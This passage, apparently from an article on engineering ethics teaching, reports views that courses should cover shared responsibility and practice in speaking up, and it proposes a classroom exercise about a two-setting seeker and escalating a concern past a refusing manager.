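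Zhu also thinks American courses wrongly picture the engineer as someone who decides alone, when responsibility is spread across an organisation. Herkert wants more practice in speaking up. He cited a study of 26 attempts to teach engineering ethics, of which only 27 percent aimed at courage, confidence or commitment. A mid-career engineer told Sukel that "Plato doesn't tell you how to escalate an issue". A class could start with the seeker that has two settings. Students would work out how many buses each setting hits, write the note to the official who must choose between them, and decide what to do if their manager refuses to send it.
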